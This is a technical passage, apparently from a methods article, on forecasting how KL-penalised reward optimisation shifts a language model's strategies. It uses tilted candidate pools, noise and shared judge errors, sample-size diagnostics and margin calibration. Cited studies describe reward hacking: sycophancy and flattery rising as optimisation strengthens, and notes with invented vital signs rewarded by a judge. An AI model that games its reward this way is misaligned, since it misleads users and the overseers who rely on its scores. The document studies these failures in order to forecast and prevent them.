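so it grows exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. Under a strong penalty, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is approximately p(1 − p)/β times the difference between the two groups' mean rewards. This is their mean-gap condition: under mild tilting, the group with the higher mean reward grows. In the original running example, flattering answers score 0.113 more than the average of the others. The approximation gives flattery a share of 5.5% at β = 1, against an exact 5.6%, and 10.4% at β = 0.1, against 12.6%.

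Under a weaker penalty, the strategy with the lower mean score can get the larger share. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where every agreeing answer scores 1, and correcting answers usually score 0 but occasionally score higher than 1. Suppose 1% of corrections score 2. The mean gap is then 0.98 in favour of agreement, and if the reference policy agrees half the time, the tilted policy agrees 83% of the time at β = 0.5. The average exponentiated scores of the two strategies are equal at β ≈ 0.22. At β = 0.1, the rare excellent corrections get most of the weight, and agreement drops below 1%. There is a 61% chance that a pool with 50 corrections contains none of the excellent ones, in which case the evaluator would predict nearly 100% agreement.

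A preference rate cannot replace the gap in mean reward either. Shapira and colleagues prove that annotators can prefer the agreeing answer in almost every comparison even though its mean reward is lower, if a few agreeing answers lose by very large margins.

They also measured the gap on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, and scored these with three public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher mean reward (a positive gap). They then had a different model generate N answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others, as the condition predicts. The evidence for RL is weaker. A checkpoint trained with PPO was more sycophantic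 than its starting model across all prompts, but this doesn't test whether the gap predicts the direction of change on each prompt.

The strategy formula can still use equal groups of 64, even though they do not reflect how often the model naturally uses each strategy. An evaluator can estimate m₁ and m₀ from these groups and multiply each by its strategy's reference share, measured separately. This helps with rare strategies, provided the instructed answers resemble those the model would give without the instruction.

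The two averages also determine how large a penalty would stop a behaviour from becoming more common. Shapira and colleagues show that subtracting β · log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of agreeing answers keeps their share at its reference level. For flattery in the original running example, this penalty is 0.10 at β = 0.1 and 0.07 at β = 0.02.

### Independent and shared errors

Scoring noise adds to the spread within each strategy. The inflation factor derived earlier, exp(σ²/(2β²)), cancels in a very large pool only if every strategy has the same σ. Otherwise, independent Gaussian noise multiplies the odds of strategy 1 against strategy 2 by

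exp((σ₁² − σ₂²)/(2β²))

With σ₁ = 0.3, σ₂ = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 0.08/0.02 = 4, so the predicted odds of the noisier strategy rise by a factor of about 55. Adding 0.4 to that strategy's reward would have the same effect, even though the judge is not biased towards either strategy.

Smaller differences in noise also matter. If a judge's scores have noise of σ = 0.08 for flattering answers and σ = 0.04 for the rest, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of 1.27 at β = 0.1 and 2.6 at β = 0.05. Averaging k scores for every candidate divides the logarithm of each factor by k.

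The factor of 55 depends on extreme errors. Half the expected weight of the noisier strategy comes from candidates whose errors exceed σ²/β = 0.9, or three standard deviations. Only about one candidate in 740 has such an error, so the factor is smaller in most small pools, which contain none, and much larger in the occasional pool that does contain one. A bounded scale may rule such errors out. If the errors were always ±0.3 for the noisier strategy and ±0.1 for the other, the factor would be 6.5, equivalent to an added reward of 0.19.

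An error shared by every answer in a strategy, by contrast, changes the strategy's odds by the same factor however many of those answers the pool contains. If the evaluator's judge overrates every formatted answer by 0.05, the odds of that strategy are multiplied by e^(0.05/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 0.05.

A scoring error shared by all of a strategy's outputs changes its estimated weight much more than independent noise of the same size. Suppose β = 0.1, all of the strategy's outputs have the same true reward, and the evaluator scores 100 of them. Independent noise of 0.06 leaves an error of about 7% in the estimated weight, after allowing for the common factor that cancels. A shared error of 0.06 raises the weight by 82%. Scoring 10,000 outputs reduces the error from independent noise to below 1%, but the shared error still raises the weight by 82%.

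Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements may contain this kind of error. They used different instructions to elicit agreement and correction, so the reward models may have rewarded the encouraging tone of the agreeing answers as well as the agreement. If the language model would not use that tone without those instructions, all 64 agreeing answers share the resulting error. An evaluator can detect shared errors only by comparing the scores with the training reward separately for each strategy.

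### When a few candidates dominate

Even with perfect scores, a pool must contain the kind of output that the tilted policy favours. Among N Gaussian scores with standard deviation s, the highest lies about s√(2 ln N) above the mean. The tilted policy's scores centre on a point s²/β above the mean. If this point is higher than the best score in the pool, the outputs that should receive most of the weight are missing, and the few highest candidates receive it instead. Setting the two distances equal gives the level of β below which this happens:

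β_c = s/√(2 ln N)

For N = 1,000 and s = 0.3, β_c is 0.08. It depends on the logarithm of N, so it falls slowly as the number of candidates grows. With a million candidates, it would be 0.057.

The same threshold appears in the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced as a simplified model of a disordered magnet. The model sums exponentials of independent Gaussian energies, just as Z sums exponentials of scores. Molchanov and Panov (2018) describe how this sum behaves as the number of terms grows in *Limit Theorems for the Alloy-type Random Energy Model*. In the notation used here, the sum divided by its expected value approaches 1 when β is above β_c and 1/2 when β equals β_c. Below β_c, the largest terms determine the sum, and it varies randomly from pool to pool however large N is. Errors follow the usual bell-shaped distribution only when β is above 2β_c, or 0.16 in the example,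 so ordinary error bars are unreliable below that value.

The threshold β_c also follows from a more general result in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015). Importance sampling estimates averages under one distribution by reweighting samples from another, as tilting a pool does. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that it needs about exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target from the sampling distribution, provided the logarithm of the weight does not vary too much under the target. The result also covers weights normalised within the sample. For Gaussian scores, the KL of the tilted policy is s²/(2β²), and solving N = exp(s²/(2β²)) for β gives β_c.

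The required pool size is approximate. At s/β = 3, the KL is 4.5 and exp(4.5) is about 90, but the theorem allows for a factor of e³ or more on either side, so a safe pool may need several thousand candidates. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives an exact condition for sample sizes near the threshold, a case Chatterjee and Diaconis had left open.

Rare strategies need a larger pool of candidates. To estimate an event's probability with small relative error, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace the KL of the target with the KL of the target restricted to the event. For a strategy S with Gaussian scores, this gives a pool size of about exp(s²/(2β²))/π_ref(S), where s is the spread of scores within the strategy. Flattery makes up 5% of reference outputs, so it needs 20 times as many candidates as a strategy with the same spread that makes up all of them.

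#### The effective number of candidates

The effective sample size condenses the weights into a single number:

N_eff = 1/Σ_i w_i²

It equals N if all the weights are the same and 1 if a single candidate takes everything. For Gaussian scores in a very large pool, it is N times the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight. The square of the average contributes exp(s²/β²) and the average of the squares exp(2s²/β²), so

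N_eff ≈ N · exp(−s²/β²)

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates the effective sample size to the χ² divergence, another measure of distance between distributions. For a Gaussian tilt, this divergence plus one is exp(s²/β²), and dividing N by it gives the effective sample size.

As β falls, this approximation fails before the estimate of Z does. Squaring a weight is equivalent to halving β, so the sum of squares stabilizes only when β/2 is above β_c. The approximation therefore holds only when β is above 2β_c, where it gives at least √N effective candidates, or about 32 out of 1,000.

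The table compares it with direct calculation for a pool whose 1,000 scores lie at evenly spaced percentiles of a Gaussian distribution with s = 0.3. Results for random pools vary around these values.

| β | N · exp(−s²/β²) | N_eff calculated from the weights | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 368 | 382 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 105 | 138 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 18 | 48 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 9.3 | 0.29 |
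| 0.08 | 0.0008 | 4.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | below 10⁻¹² | 1.6 | 0.77 |

At β = 0.1, the formula gives less than one candidate, which is impossible. The threshold β_c is still below 0.1, but one candidate already holds 29% of the weight, so the change is gradual in a pool of this size. The results depend only on the ratio s/β, so if all the candidates deserved the same reward and judge noise of 0.06 were the only source of spread, the last row would apply at β = 0.01. One candidate that scored high by chance would then hold most of the predicted weight.

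#### Equal noise in a small pool

Equal noise no longer cancels once a few candidates dominate. Suppose the pool has 60 direct, 35 formatted and 5 flattering answers, with the original fixed rewards for each strategy and one noisy score per answer (σ = 0.06). As β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the highest-scoring candidate, which would always be a flattering answer if there were no noise. But the formatted answers have seven times as many chances of a large positive error, and one of them often overcomes flattery's true margin of 0.05. A flattering answer scores highest in only 44% of pools, so more than half would yield a forecast with almost no flattery.

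Molchanov and Panov also study an equal mixture of two Gaussian groups, which resembles a pool with two strategies. The threshold depends on the spread of each group and the gap between their means. When strategies differ, a single β_c computed from the pooled standard deviation is only a rough guide, so the evaluator should also look at the weights within each strategy.

### Checking a pool

The largest weight is the simplest diagnostic. Chatterjee and Diaconis propose averaging it over repeated samples of the same size and accepting that size if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. They tried this on a problem from Donald Knuth, who used random paths to estimate how many paths across a 10-by-10 grid never cross themselves. The average largest weight was above 0.2 with 1,000 samples, small at around 10,000 and negligible at 100,000.

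A threshold of 0.01 is strict for candidate pools. The largest of N weights can't be below 1/N, so a pool of 100 can never pass. The 1,000-candidate pool in the table fails even at β = 0.3, where it has 382 effective candidates. An evaluator who needs only rough shares can accept a higher threshold, but a forecast in which one response holds 20% of the weight mostly describes that response.

The effective sample size also detects cases where several candidates share the weight. In the running example without spread or noise, a pool of 100 has 75 effective candidates at β = 0.1 and 12 at β = 0.02. At β = 0.02, the predicted 63% share of flattery comes from only five texts. Calculating N_eff separately for each strategy shows this.

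A low effective sample size is a reliable warning, but a high one can be misleading. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a related check, which estimates the variance of the result from the same samples, can pass long before the result is accurate, because samples that miss the important outputs look consistent with each other. They suspect, but did not prove, that normalised versions have the same weakness. Checking the largest weight can fail in this way too. In their counterexample, one point out of a very large number carries half the target probability, and all the weights are equal until a sample includes that point. The rare excellent corrections described above would cause the same failure.

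The third check is to split the pool at random into two halves, predict the shares from each, and repeat with different splits. When errors are roughly Gaussian, half the typical difference between the two predictions estimates the standard error of the full-pool prediction. When one candidate dominates, the prediction from a half changes sharply depending on whether that half contains it. If a widely spread strategy has a larger predicted share in the full pool than in the average of the halves, the pool is probably still too small to represent its best outputs. This check cannot reveal an error shared by both halves or a behaviour missing from the whole pool.

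If the pool fails these checks, scoring each candidate more times reduces the part of the spread that comes from noise. If the candidates really differ in reward, only more candidates or a higher effective temperature will help.

### Dividing the gain between true reward and noise

Tilting raises the average score, but part of the increase can come from selecting lucky errors. Write each score as v + ε, where v is the true reward with variance τ² and ε is independent noise with variance σ². The tilting factor splits into two:

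exp((v + ε)/β) = exp(v/β) · exp(ε/β)

Since v and ε are independent, each factor tilts its own distribution. Multiplying a Gaussian density by exp(v/β) and renormalising shifts its mean by the variance divided by β and leaves its spread unchanged. The average true reward therefore rises by τ²/β and the average error by σ²/β. The share of the apparent gain that is real is

τ²/(τ² + σ²)

which is the intraclass correlation for scores within one prompt.

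In the running example, τ was 0.053 and single judge scores had σ = 0.06. If we treat the true rewards and the scoring errors as Gaussian, tilting at β = 0.1 raises the average true reward by 0.028 and the average error by 0.036. The predicted average score would therefore rise by 0.064, and 56% of that increase would be noise. Shrinking the scores towards their mean corrects for this, and the next section explains how.

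The trained policy will get the extra 0.036 only if ε is a fixed error in the reward model used for training, and even then its answers will be no better.

In a large pool, independent noise doesn't change the predicted rise in true reward at a fixed β. If the evaluator instead chooses β to match a KL budget, noise lowers the predicted rise, because it raises the measured divergence to (τ² + σ²)/(2β²) and so leads to a larger β. To match a KL of 1 with these noisy scores, the evaluator would choose β ≈ 0.057 instead of 0.037 and predict a true gain of 0.050 instead of 0.075.

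The split into two factors does not require Gaussian distributions. If the errors are independent of the true reward and the averages of the exponentials are finite, exact tilting never lowers the true reward, however weak the penalty. A fall in quality under strong optimisation must then have another cause, such as errors that are larger for bad answers or errors with very heavy tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that, with light-tailed independent errors, the optimal policy under a KL penalty gains true utility, and this gain can become arbitrarily large. It also proves that, with heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn an arbitrarily high measured reward with almost no gain in true utility. These errors can also make the average of exp(ε/β) infinite, so the tilted policy may not exist. A reward model with unbounded outputs might have this problem, but a judge limited to grades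 from 0 to 1 cannot.

### How preference data limits useful KL

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) applies tilting to large candidate pools to study how errors in a learned reward model limit the true gain. The paper uses a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators and treats its scores as the true, or gold, reward. It then trains smaller proxy reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on the large model's preferences between pairs of responses. The number of these comparisons, M, ranges from 600 to 300,000, at 300 per prompt.

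For evaluation, they used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to sample 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They tilted each pool by the proxy's scores, used the resulting weights to calculate the average gold reward and the KL, and recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any tilting strength. They then repeated the analysis, picking the best of N responses instead of tilting.

Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation σ_g. A policy with divergence K from the reference can raise the average gold reward by at most σ_g√(2K). Tilting by the gold reward itself reaches this limit, since its gain of σ_g²/β and its KL of σ_g²/(2β²) satisfy the formula exactly. The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and if a fraction p of all possible responses suits a given prompt, the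 comparisons carry information about roughly 2pM relevant ones. The best of that many Gaussian values is about σ_g√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean. Together, the two limits give

gain ≤ σ_g · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Useful KL is therefore on the order of log(pM), where p stands for how well comparisons on some prompts inform others. A policy with less KL than this leaves some of the data's information unused. Optimising past this level cannot raise the bound and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Ten times as many comparisons increase the useful KL by only about 2.3. The paper does not measure p, so the formula does not give a KL budget for a particular dataset.

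Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold reward depends on M by fitting the curve a + b√(log M) to ten proxy models in each setting. With error-free labels, the fits for tilting had an R² of 0.991 for the smallest proxy, 0.989 for the middle one and 0.970 for the largest, where 1 would be a perfect fit. When they drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them, R² fell to 0.947 for the smallest proxy and 0.953 for the middle one.

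These results clearly rule out gains proportional to M or √M, but the evidence that gains grow with √(log M) is weaker. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost as well with error-free labels and slightly better with noisy ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. The results for the larger proxies favoured the square root when labels were error-free. The Gaussian assumption is also approximate. In four prompts the authors examined, the gold rewards were skewed towards low values, so the best responses stood out less than a Gaussian distribution would suggest.

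The pools of 8,192 candidates cannot represent a KL above log 8,192, or about 9.0, and estimates become unreliable before that point. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies in these tests and list policy training as future work. Their results show how much gold reward a policy can gain from tilting by a proxy reward, but not how closely a trained policy would match the tilted one.

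## Calibrating reward margins and stating the prediction as a range

Benchmarks usually measure a reward model's ranking accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the better response gets the higher score. This doesn't measure the size of the margin between the two scores, which the tilting formula depends on. An increasing transformation of the scores preserves every ranking, but unless it only adds a constant, it changes the margins and therefore the tilted policy.

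In the running example, suppose the reward for flattery (strategy C) is 0.625 instead of 0.65. This halves its margin over the long, formatted answer (strategy B) but doesn't change the order of the strategies, so both sets of scores have the same ranking accuracy.

| β | Shares of A, B and C, original margins | Shares of A, B and C, B–C margin halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.338, 0.536, 0.126 | 0.348, 0.551, 0.101 |
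| 0.05 | 0.143, 0.617, 0.240 | 0.158, 0.681, 0.160 |
| 0.02 | 0.004, 0.363, 0.632 | 0.008, 0.662, 0.330 |
| 0.01 | 0.000, 0.045, 0.955 | 0.000, 0.365, 0.635 |

At β = 0.02, most responses are predicted to flatter the user under the original scores, while two thirds are predicted to be formatted answers under the altered scores. An evaluator therefore needs margins calibrated to match the size of the training reward or preference rate they represent.

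### Testing margins against preference rates

A Bradley–Terry margin of 1 means that the higher-scoring response is preferred 73% of the time, and a margin of 2 means 88%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single score has no such meaning and is not the probability that the response is correct. A judge's grades from 0 to 1 don't imply preference rates either, because they aren't fitted to comparisons.

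To test the margins, an evaluator takes comparisons that the reward model was not trained on, converts each margin to a predicted preference rate with σ(Δ), and groups pairs with similar predictions. If labellers choose the higher-scoring response in only 60% of the pairs with predictions near 73%, the margins in that group are too large. The expected calibration error summarises the test as the average gap between the predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of pairs in each group.

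In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) apply this error measure to reward models on RewardBench2, a benchmark with four candidate responses to each prompt. They exponentiate and normalise the scores to get each response's probability of being the best, which is the same calculation as tilting four equally likely candidates at β = 1. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect and was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, where a small mistake can make a whole answer wrong.

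A reward model can look well calibrated overall even when its margins for particular strategies are wrong. Thies and colleagues show that pooling predictions of the same size lets opposite errors cancel. Suppose a reward model predicts that labellers will prefer formatted to direct answers 60% of the time, and flattering to direct answers also 60% of the time, but the actual rates are 70% and 50%. With equal numbers of each comparison, the pooled rate is 60%, matching the prediction. The correct margins are 0.85 and 0, but the model gives 0.41 for both. The evaluator should therefore test calibration separately for each pair of strategies.

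Measuring small margins from preference rates takes many comparisons. Near even odds, a margin estimated from n comparisons has a standard error of about 2/√n. A standard error of 0.01, half of β in the third row of the table, would take about 40,000 comparisons. A more practical approach is to fit a correction to many pairs with larger margins and assume that it also holds for the small ones.

### Fitting a scale factor or a curve

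The simplest correction multiplies every margin by one factor c. For each held-out comparison i, let Δ_i be the preferred response's score minus the other response's score. The evaluator chooses the c that maximises

Σ_i log σ(c · Δ_i)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Fitting c is the same regression with c as the only coefficient and no intercept. An intercept would mean that labellers favoured whichever response came first. If a margin of 2 corresponds to a preference rate of 73%, instead of the 88% expected when c is 1, then c is 0.5. With 1,000 comparisons, a standard deviation of 1 in the margins, and c near 1, the standard error of c is about 0.08.

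Multiplying the scores by c changes only the effective temperature, from β to β/c, so it cannot correct one margin that is too small relative to the others, as when only the B–C margin is halved. A monotone curve, usually fitted by isotonic regression, is more flexible. Isotonic regression sorts the pairs by margin and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed preference rate falls as the margin rises. Fitting the curve requires more data than fitting a single factor, and its flat steps assign the same preference rate to different margins. A group in which the higher-scoring response always won would get an infinite margin unless the evaluator caps it.

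A curve fitted to margins can also give inconsistent results. Suppose it converts margins of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 to 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10. In the running example, flattery then beats the direct answer by 0.10 when the two are compared with each other, but by 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13 when each is compared with the formatted answer and the margins are added. The tilting formula needs one reward for each output, and only a straight line through zero, which is the single-factor fit, always avoids this conflict. The evaluator can instead fit an increasing function h to the scores and model the preference rate as σ(h(r₁) − h(r₂)). A reward model's zero is arbitrary for each prompt, so the evaluator should subtract each prompt's average score before fitting h.

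If a judge overrates all flattering answers, a flattering answer and a direct one with the same score may deserve different rewards. No increasing function of the score can correct this, because it assigns both answers the same reward. Correcting it requires a separate offset for each strategy in the regression.

### What to calibrate against

*RRC* (2026) argues that the reward difference between two responses should be proportional to the gap in their underlying quality. This is a sensible aim for someone designing a reward, but a forecaster has to match the reward that the run will optimise, even if it is badly designed.

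If the run will optimise the raw scores of a reward model and the evaluator has that model, its margins need no adjustment for the forecast. Suppose comparisons with human labels show that these margins are twice as large as they should be, so c = 0.5. At β = 0.05, the forecast for the run still uses the raw scores and gives shares of 0.143, 0.617 and 0.240. Multiplying the margins by 0.5 gives 0.338, 0.536 and 0.126, which is the forecast for a run at the same β with a reward calibrated to those labellers. Only the first forecast describes the planned run, but comparing it with the second shows how much of the predicted flattery comes from exaggerated margins.

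Calibration to human preferences also depends on whose preferences are used. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) defines calibration relative to a target human population and notes that a language-model judge's preferences may not match that population's.

An evaluator who scores the pool with a cheaper judge should score a sample of outputs with both the judge and the training reward, subtract each prompt's average from each set of scores, and regress the training reward on the judge's score. The slope converts the judge's margins to training-reward margins. This needs no preference labels, and each output gives a numerical comparison instead of a single win or loss. If the training reward is random, the evaluator should average several draws or use enough outputs for the errors to average out.

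### Shrinkage as a higher temperature

The regression slope also corrects for random noise in the judge's scores, which inflates the highest scores in a pool. The noise level alone is enough to derive the same correction.

Suppose the true scores v of the candidates for one prompt follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The observed score is s = v + ε, where ε is independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². Given s, the probability density of v is proportional to

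exp(−(v − μ)²/(2τ²) − (s − v)²/(2σ²))

Completing the square in v gives another Gaussian, with mean and variance

v̂ = μ + λ(s − μ) and λσ², where λ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The best estimate therefore keeps a fraction λ of each score's deviation from the mean. Putting v̂ into the tilting formula gives

exp(v̂/β) = exp((1 − λ)μ/β) · exp(s/(β/λ))

The first factor is the same for every candidate and cancels, so shrinking the scores has the same effect as tilting the raw scores at a temperature of β/λ. The remaining uncertainty about v multiplies the expected value of exp(v/β) by exp(λσ²/(2β²)), which is also the same for every candidate. Shrinkage therefore gives the correct relative expected weights as well as the best estimates of the scores.

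With τ = 0.053 and σ = 0.06, λ is 0.44, and a forecast from single scores at β = 0.1 would use a temperature of 0.23. Averaging five scores per candidate raises λ to 0.80 and lowers the temperature to 0.126. An evaluator who has already multiplied the scores by a regression slope should not shrink them again if the regression used the same number of scores per output as the forecast. The evaluator also should not shrink scores from the frozen reward model that will train the policy, because their errors are part of the training reward.

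The derivation assumes Gaussian scores, equal noise for all candidates, and one common mean. The last assumption fails in the running example, where all the real variation is between strategies. In a large pool where each candidate is scored once, noise hardly changes the strategies' average scores. It inflates each strategy's total weight by about the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized. Tilting at β = 0.05 would therefore give the correct 24% for flattery. Raising the temperature to 0.05/0.44 would lower the prediction to about 12%, because it shrinks the well-measured differences between strategies as much as it shrinks the noise.

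The remedy is to shrink each score towards the average of its own strategy S:

v̂ = m_S + λ_S(s − m_S), with λ_S = τ_S²/(τ_S² + σ²)

Here m_S is the strategy's mean score and τ_S² is the variance of true scores within it. If every output in a strategy has the same true reward, λ_S is zero and each candidate receives the strategy's mean score. This adjustment preserves the gaps between strategies, so it is no longer equivalent to a single change of temperature.

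If strategies differ in spread, the factor exp(λ_Sσ²/(2β²)) no longer cancels, so it has to stay in the weights. In the earlier variant, direct answers have a true spread of 0.12 and the others 0.05. With σ = 0.06, λ_S is 0.80 for direct answers and 0.41 for the rest. At β = 0.05, omitting the factor would make the predicted odds of direct answers about a quarter too low.

### Other remedies

| Remedy | What it corrects | Main cost | What it leaves |
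|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat scoring | Random differences between calls | k calls per candidate | Consistent errors of the judge |
| Shrinkage | Overestimated margins due to noise | An estimate of σ and of the true spread | Consistent errors, wrong order |
| Ensemble of scorers | Errors that differ between scorers | Several models or judges | Errors they share |
| Quantile calibration | Different score scales across prompts | Extra samples for every prompt | Wrong order, and it discards margin size |
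| Envelope sampling | Consistent errors on outputs that training would favour | Expert labels and sampling from an optimised policy | Errors the labels or the correction miss |

An ensemble of reward models is useful for a forecast when the training reward will also be an ensemble, or when developers have not yet trained the final reward model. If a single model will supply the training reward, averaging it with others makes the forecast worse. Averaging models that disagree also shrinks the reward margins, so the evaluator has to rescale the average to match the training reward.

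#### Quantile calibration

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses "calibrated reward" in a different sense. It replaces a response's score with the probability that the response beats another one sampled from the reference policy for the same prompt, counting a tie as half a win. Any increasing transformation of the scores leaves this probability unchanged. If there are no ties, the calibrated rewards of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt.

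For a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness, the average gap between a response's score and its quantile was 0.22, measured on 100 responses to each of ten prompts. Applying the same function (square, cube or square root) to the scores for all prompts left the gap above 0.15, while calibrating each prompt separately reduced it to 0.02. Training with the calibrated reward gave better win rates for a given KL than two competing methods.

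Quantile calibration belongs in the forecast only if the training run applies it. A run that optimises raw scores need not follow their quantiles, so the gap of 0.22 does not measure forecast error. In the running example, the strategies have quantiles of 0.300, 0.775 and 0.975. At β = 0.1, tilting by these quantiles gives shares of 0.007, 0.483 and 0.510, compared with 0.338, 0.536 and 0.126 for the raw rewards. Halving the B–C margin would not change the quantiles.

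The evaluator also has to copy the exact version. To save computation, Balashankar and colleagues use an approximation that raises each score to the power that makes the prompt's median score 0.5. The median in the running example is already 0.50, so this approximation leaves the rewards unchanged and predicts 12.6% flattery instead of 51%.

#### Envelope sampling

Calibrating on typical outputs can miss the errors that matter most. In the running example, about five of 100 random outputs are flattering, but flattery makes up 63% of the tilted policy at β = 0.02. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) covers which outputs experts should label before developers correct a judge and train on it.

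They compare training on the corrected reward r with training on the true reward h, and bound the shortfall in the KL-penalised objective. Converted to the notation used here (their β is the inverse), the bound is

shortfall ≤ (1/(2β)) · C · Var_ρ(h − r)

where ρ is the distribution from which the labelled outputs come. The variance measures the errors that remain on such outputs. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio between an output's probability under a policy that training could produce and its probability under ρ. It is large when ρ rarely samples something that the trained policy might favour.

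To keep C small, they assume that both h and r lie within a set distance of the original judge's scores. Each reward within that distance has its own tilted policy. To build the envelope, they take each output's highest probability under any of these policies and normalise the results. In practice, they sample from a policy optimised against the uncorrected judge and accept its less likely outputs more often.

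One experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes, using a judge that rewarded complete notes even when they included invented vital signs. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions using only eight labelled notes, with a language model supplying the labels in place of the physicians who would normally do so. Training raised the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight came from the base model, but the share fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope.

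The other experiment tested flattery directly by having the model answer trivia questions after the user stated a wrong belief, with a judge that rewarded agreement. Exact tilting by the judge's scores at β = 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. With 256 labels on the base model's answers, the tilted error rate was still above 33%, but with 256 envelope labels it was 2.1%. These policies were calculated from the formula, so the result shows the effect of the choice of labels but doesn't show how closely RL follows the tilt.

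A forecaster can use the same idea when scoring the whole pool with the training reward is impractical and a substitute judge scores it instead. The forecaster should use the training reward to score some of the candidates with the highest predicted weights, as well as some outputs from rarer strategies that would gain weight if the substitute judge were slightly wrong.

### Evidence on accuracy and margin size

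The best evidence in favour of ranking accuracy comes from Frick, Li and colleagues' *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). They trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of nine reward models, then collected 12,190 votes from people comparing the resulting models' answers. Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted these votes better than the other measures they tried, including measures of confidence. The correlation reached 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by its weakest prompt categories.

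Frick and colleagues trained with DPO on pairs made from the highest-scoring of 16 responses and another chosen by its rank. Any increasing transformation of a reward model's scores would have produced the same pairs, so the experiment could not detect an effect of margin size. They also caution that online RL may have different requirements.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately shrank the margins of a ground-truth reward by squeezing its scores together without changing their order, so its accuracy was exactly 1. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on this reward and on five learned reward models with accuracies of 0.59 to 0.66 on the model's own outputs. The ground-truth reward rose much more slowly with the squeezed scores than with the less accurate reward models. After one pass through the data, its increase correlated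 at 0.83 with the variance of the training reward, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own outputs, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy.

These correlations rest on only six rewards, one of which was designed as an extreme case. The paper explains them by proving that low reward variance slows policy-gradient training. The tilting formula gives a separate reason to expect less change, since smaller margins at the same β also bring the optimum closer to the reference policy. Large margins do not make up for an inaccurate reward model. In a further experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score but not in the ground truth, because it was inaccurate.

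Later results also suggest that accuracy alone predicts RL poorly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each. It proposed a version of accuracy that ignores a misranking if the worse response still scores below the policy's average, because training is unlikely to favour it. This version usually predicted gains from training better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) calls the RewardBench benchmark useful but not always predictive, and found that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores largely by making answers longer.

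In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well at picking the best of several responses, but two of them quickly led to worse answers when used for PPO. Picking the best response uses only the ranking, while PPO uses the margins, so the result is consistent with the idea that margins matter. PPO also moves the policy towards new kinds of output, which could explain the difference just as well. None of these experiments tests whether calibrating the margins improves a forecast of the trained policy's behaviour, and Thies and colleagues leave the effect of calibration on fine-tuning to future work, so the case for calibrated margins rests mainly on the tilting formula.

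### Reporting a range

After calibration, some error remains in the scores and the temperature. Because tilting is nonlinear, a forecast from the best estimates gives one set of shares without showing how far this error could move them. The evaluator can find out by repeating the forecast many times with scores redrawn from the noise model.

Each redraw samples a candidate's true score from a Gaussian with mean v̂ and variance λ_Sσ²/k, where k is the number of scores averaged and λ_S is computed with σ²/k as the noise variance. Adding fresh noise to the observed scores instead would count the noise twice. The strategy means m_S are also estimates, so each redraw should vary them by their standard errors. An error shared by all of a strategy's candidates needs a separate draw for each strategy, with a size taken from the comparison with the training reward. If a judge overrates flattery in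 general, that draw must be the same for every prompt, or the error will wrongly average out. Resampling the candidates adds the uncertainty from having a small pool.

The evaluator then repeats the calculation at each plausible temperature. If it is unclear whether rewards were normalised, the evaluator should run these forecasts with and without normalisation, because dividing by each prompt's standard deviation is not equivalent to choosing one β for all prompts.

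In the running example, suppose the pool has 60 direct, 35 formatted and 5 flattering answers, each scored five times with σ = 0.06. Assume that answers within a strategy have equal true rewards, that the reference shares are known, and that the estimated means happen to be correct. Assume also that all answers within a strategy share an error, which is independent across strategies and has a standard deviation of 0.02. The table gives approximate ranges that contain 90% of the redrawn forecasts.

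| β | A: direct | B: long, formatted | C: flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 25–44% | 43–64% | 8–18% |
| 0.05 | 6–27% | 39–78% | 11–44% |
| 0.02 | 0–3% | 4–88% | 12–96% |

Without the shared error, the range for flattery at β = 0.02 would be 37% to 83%. More repeat scores could narrow that range, but they would not reduce the shared error.

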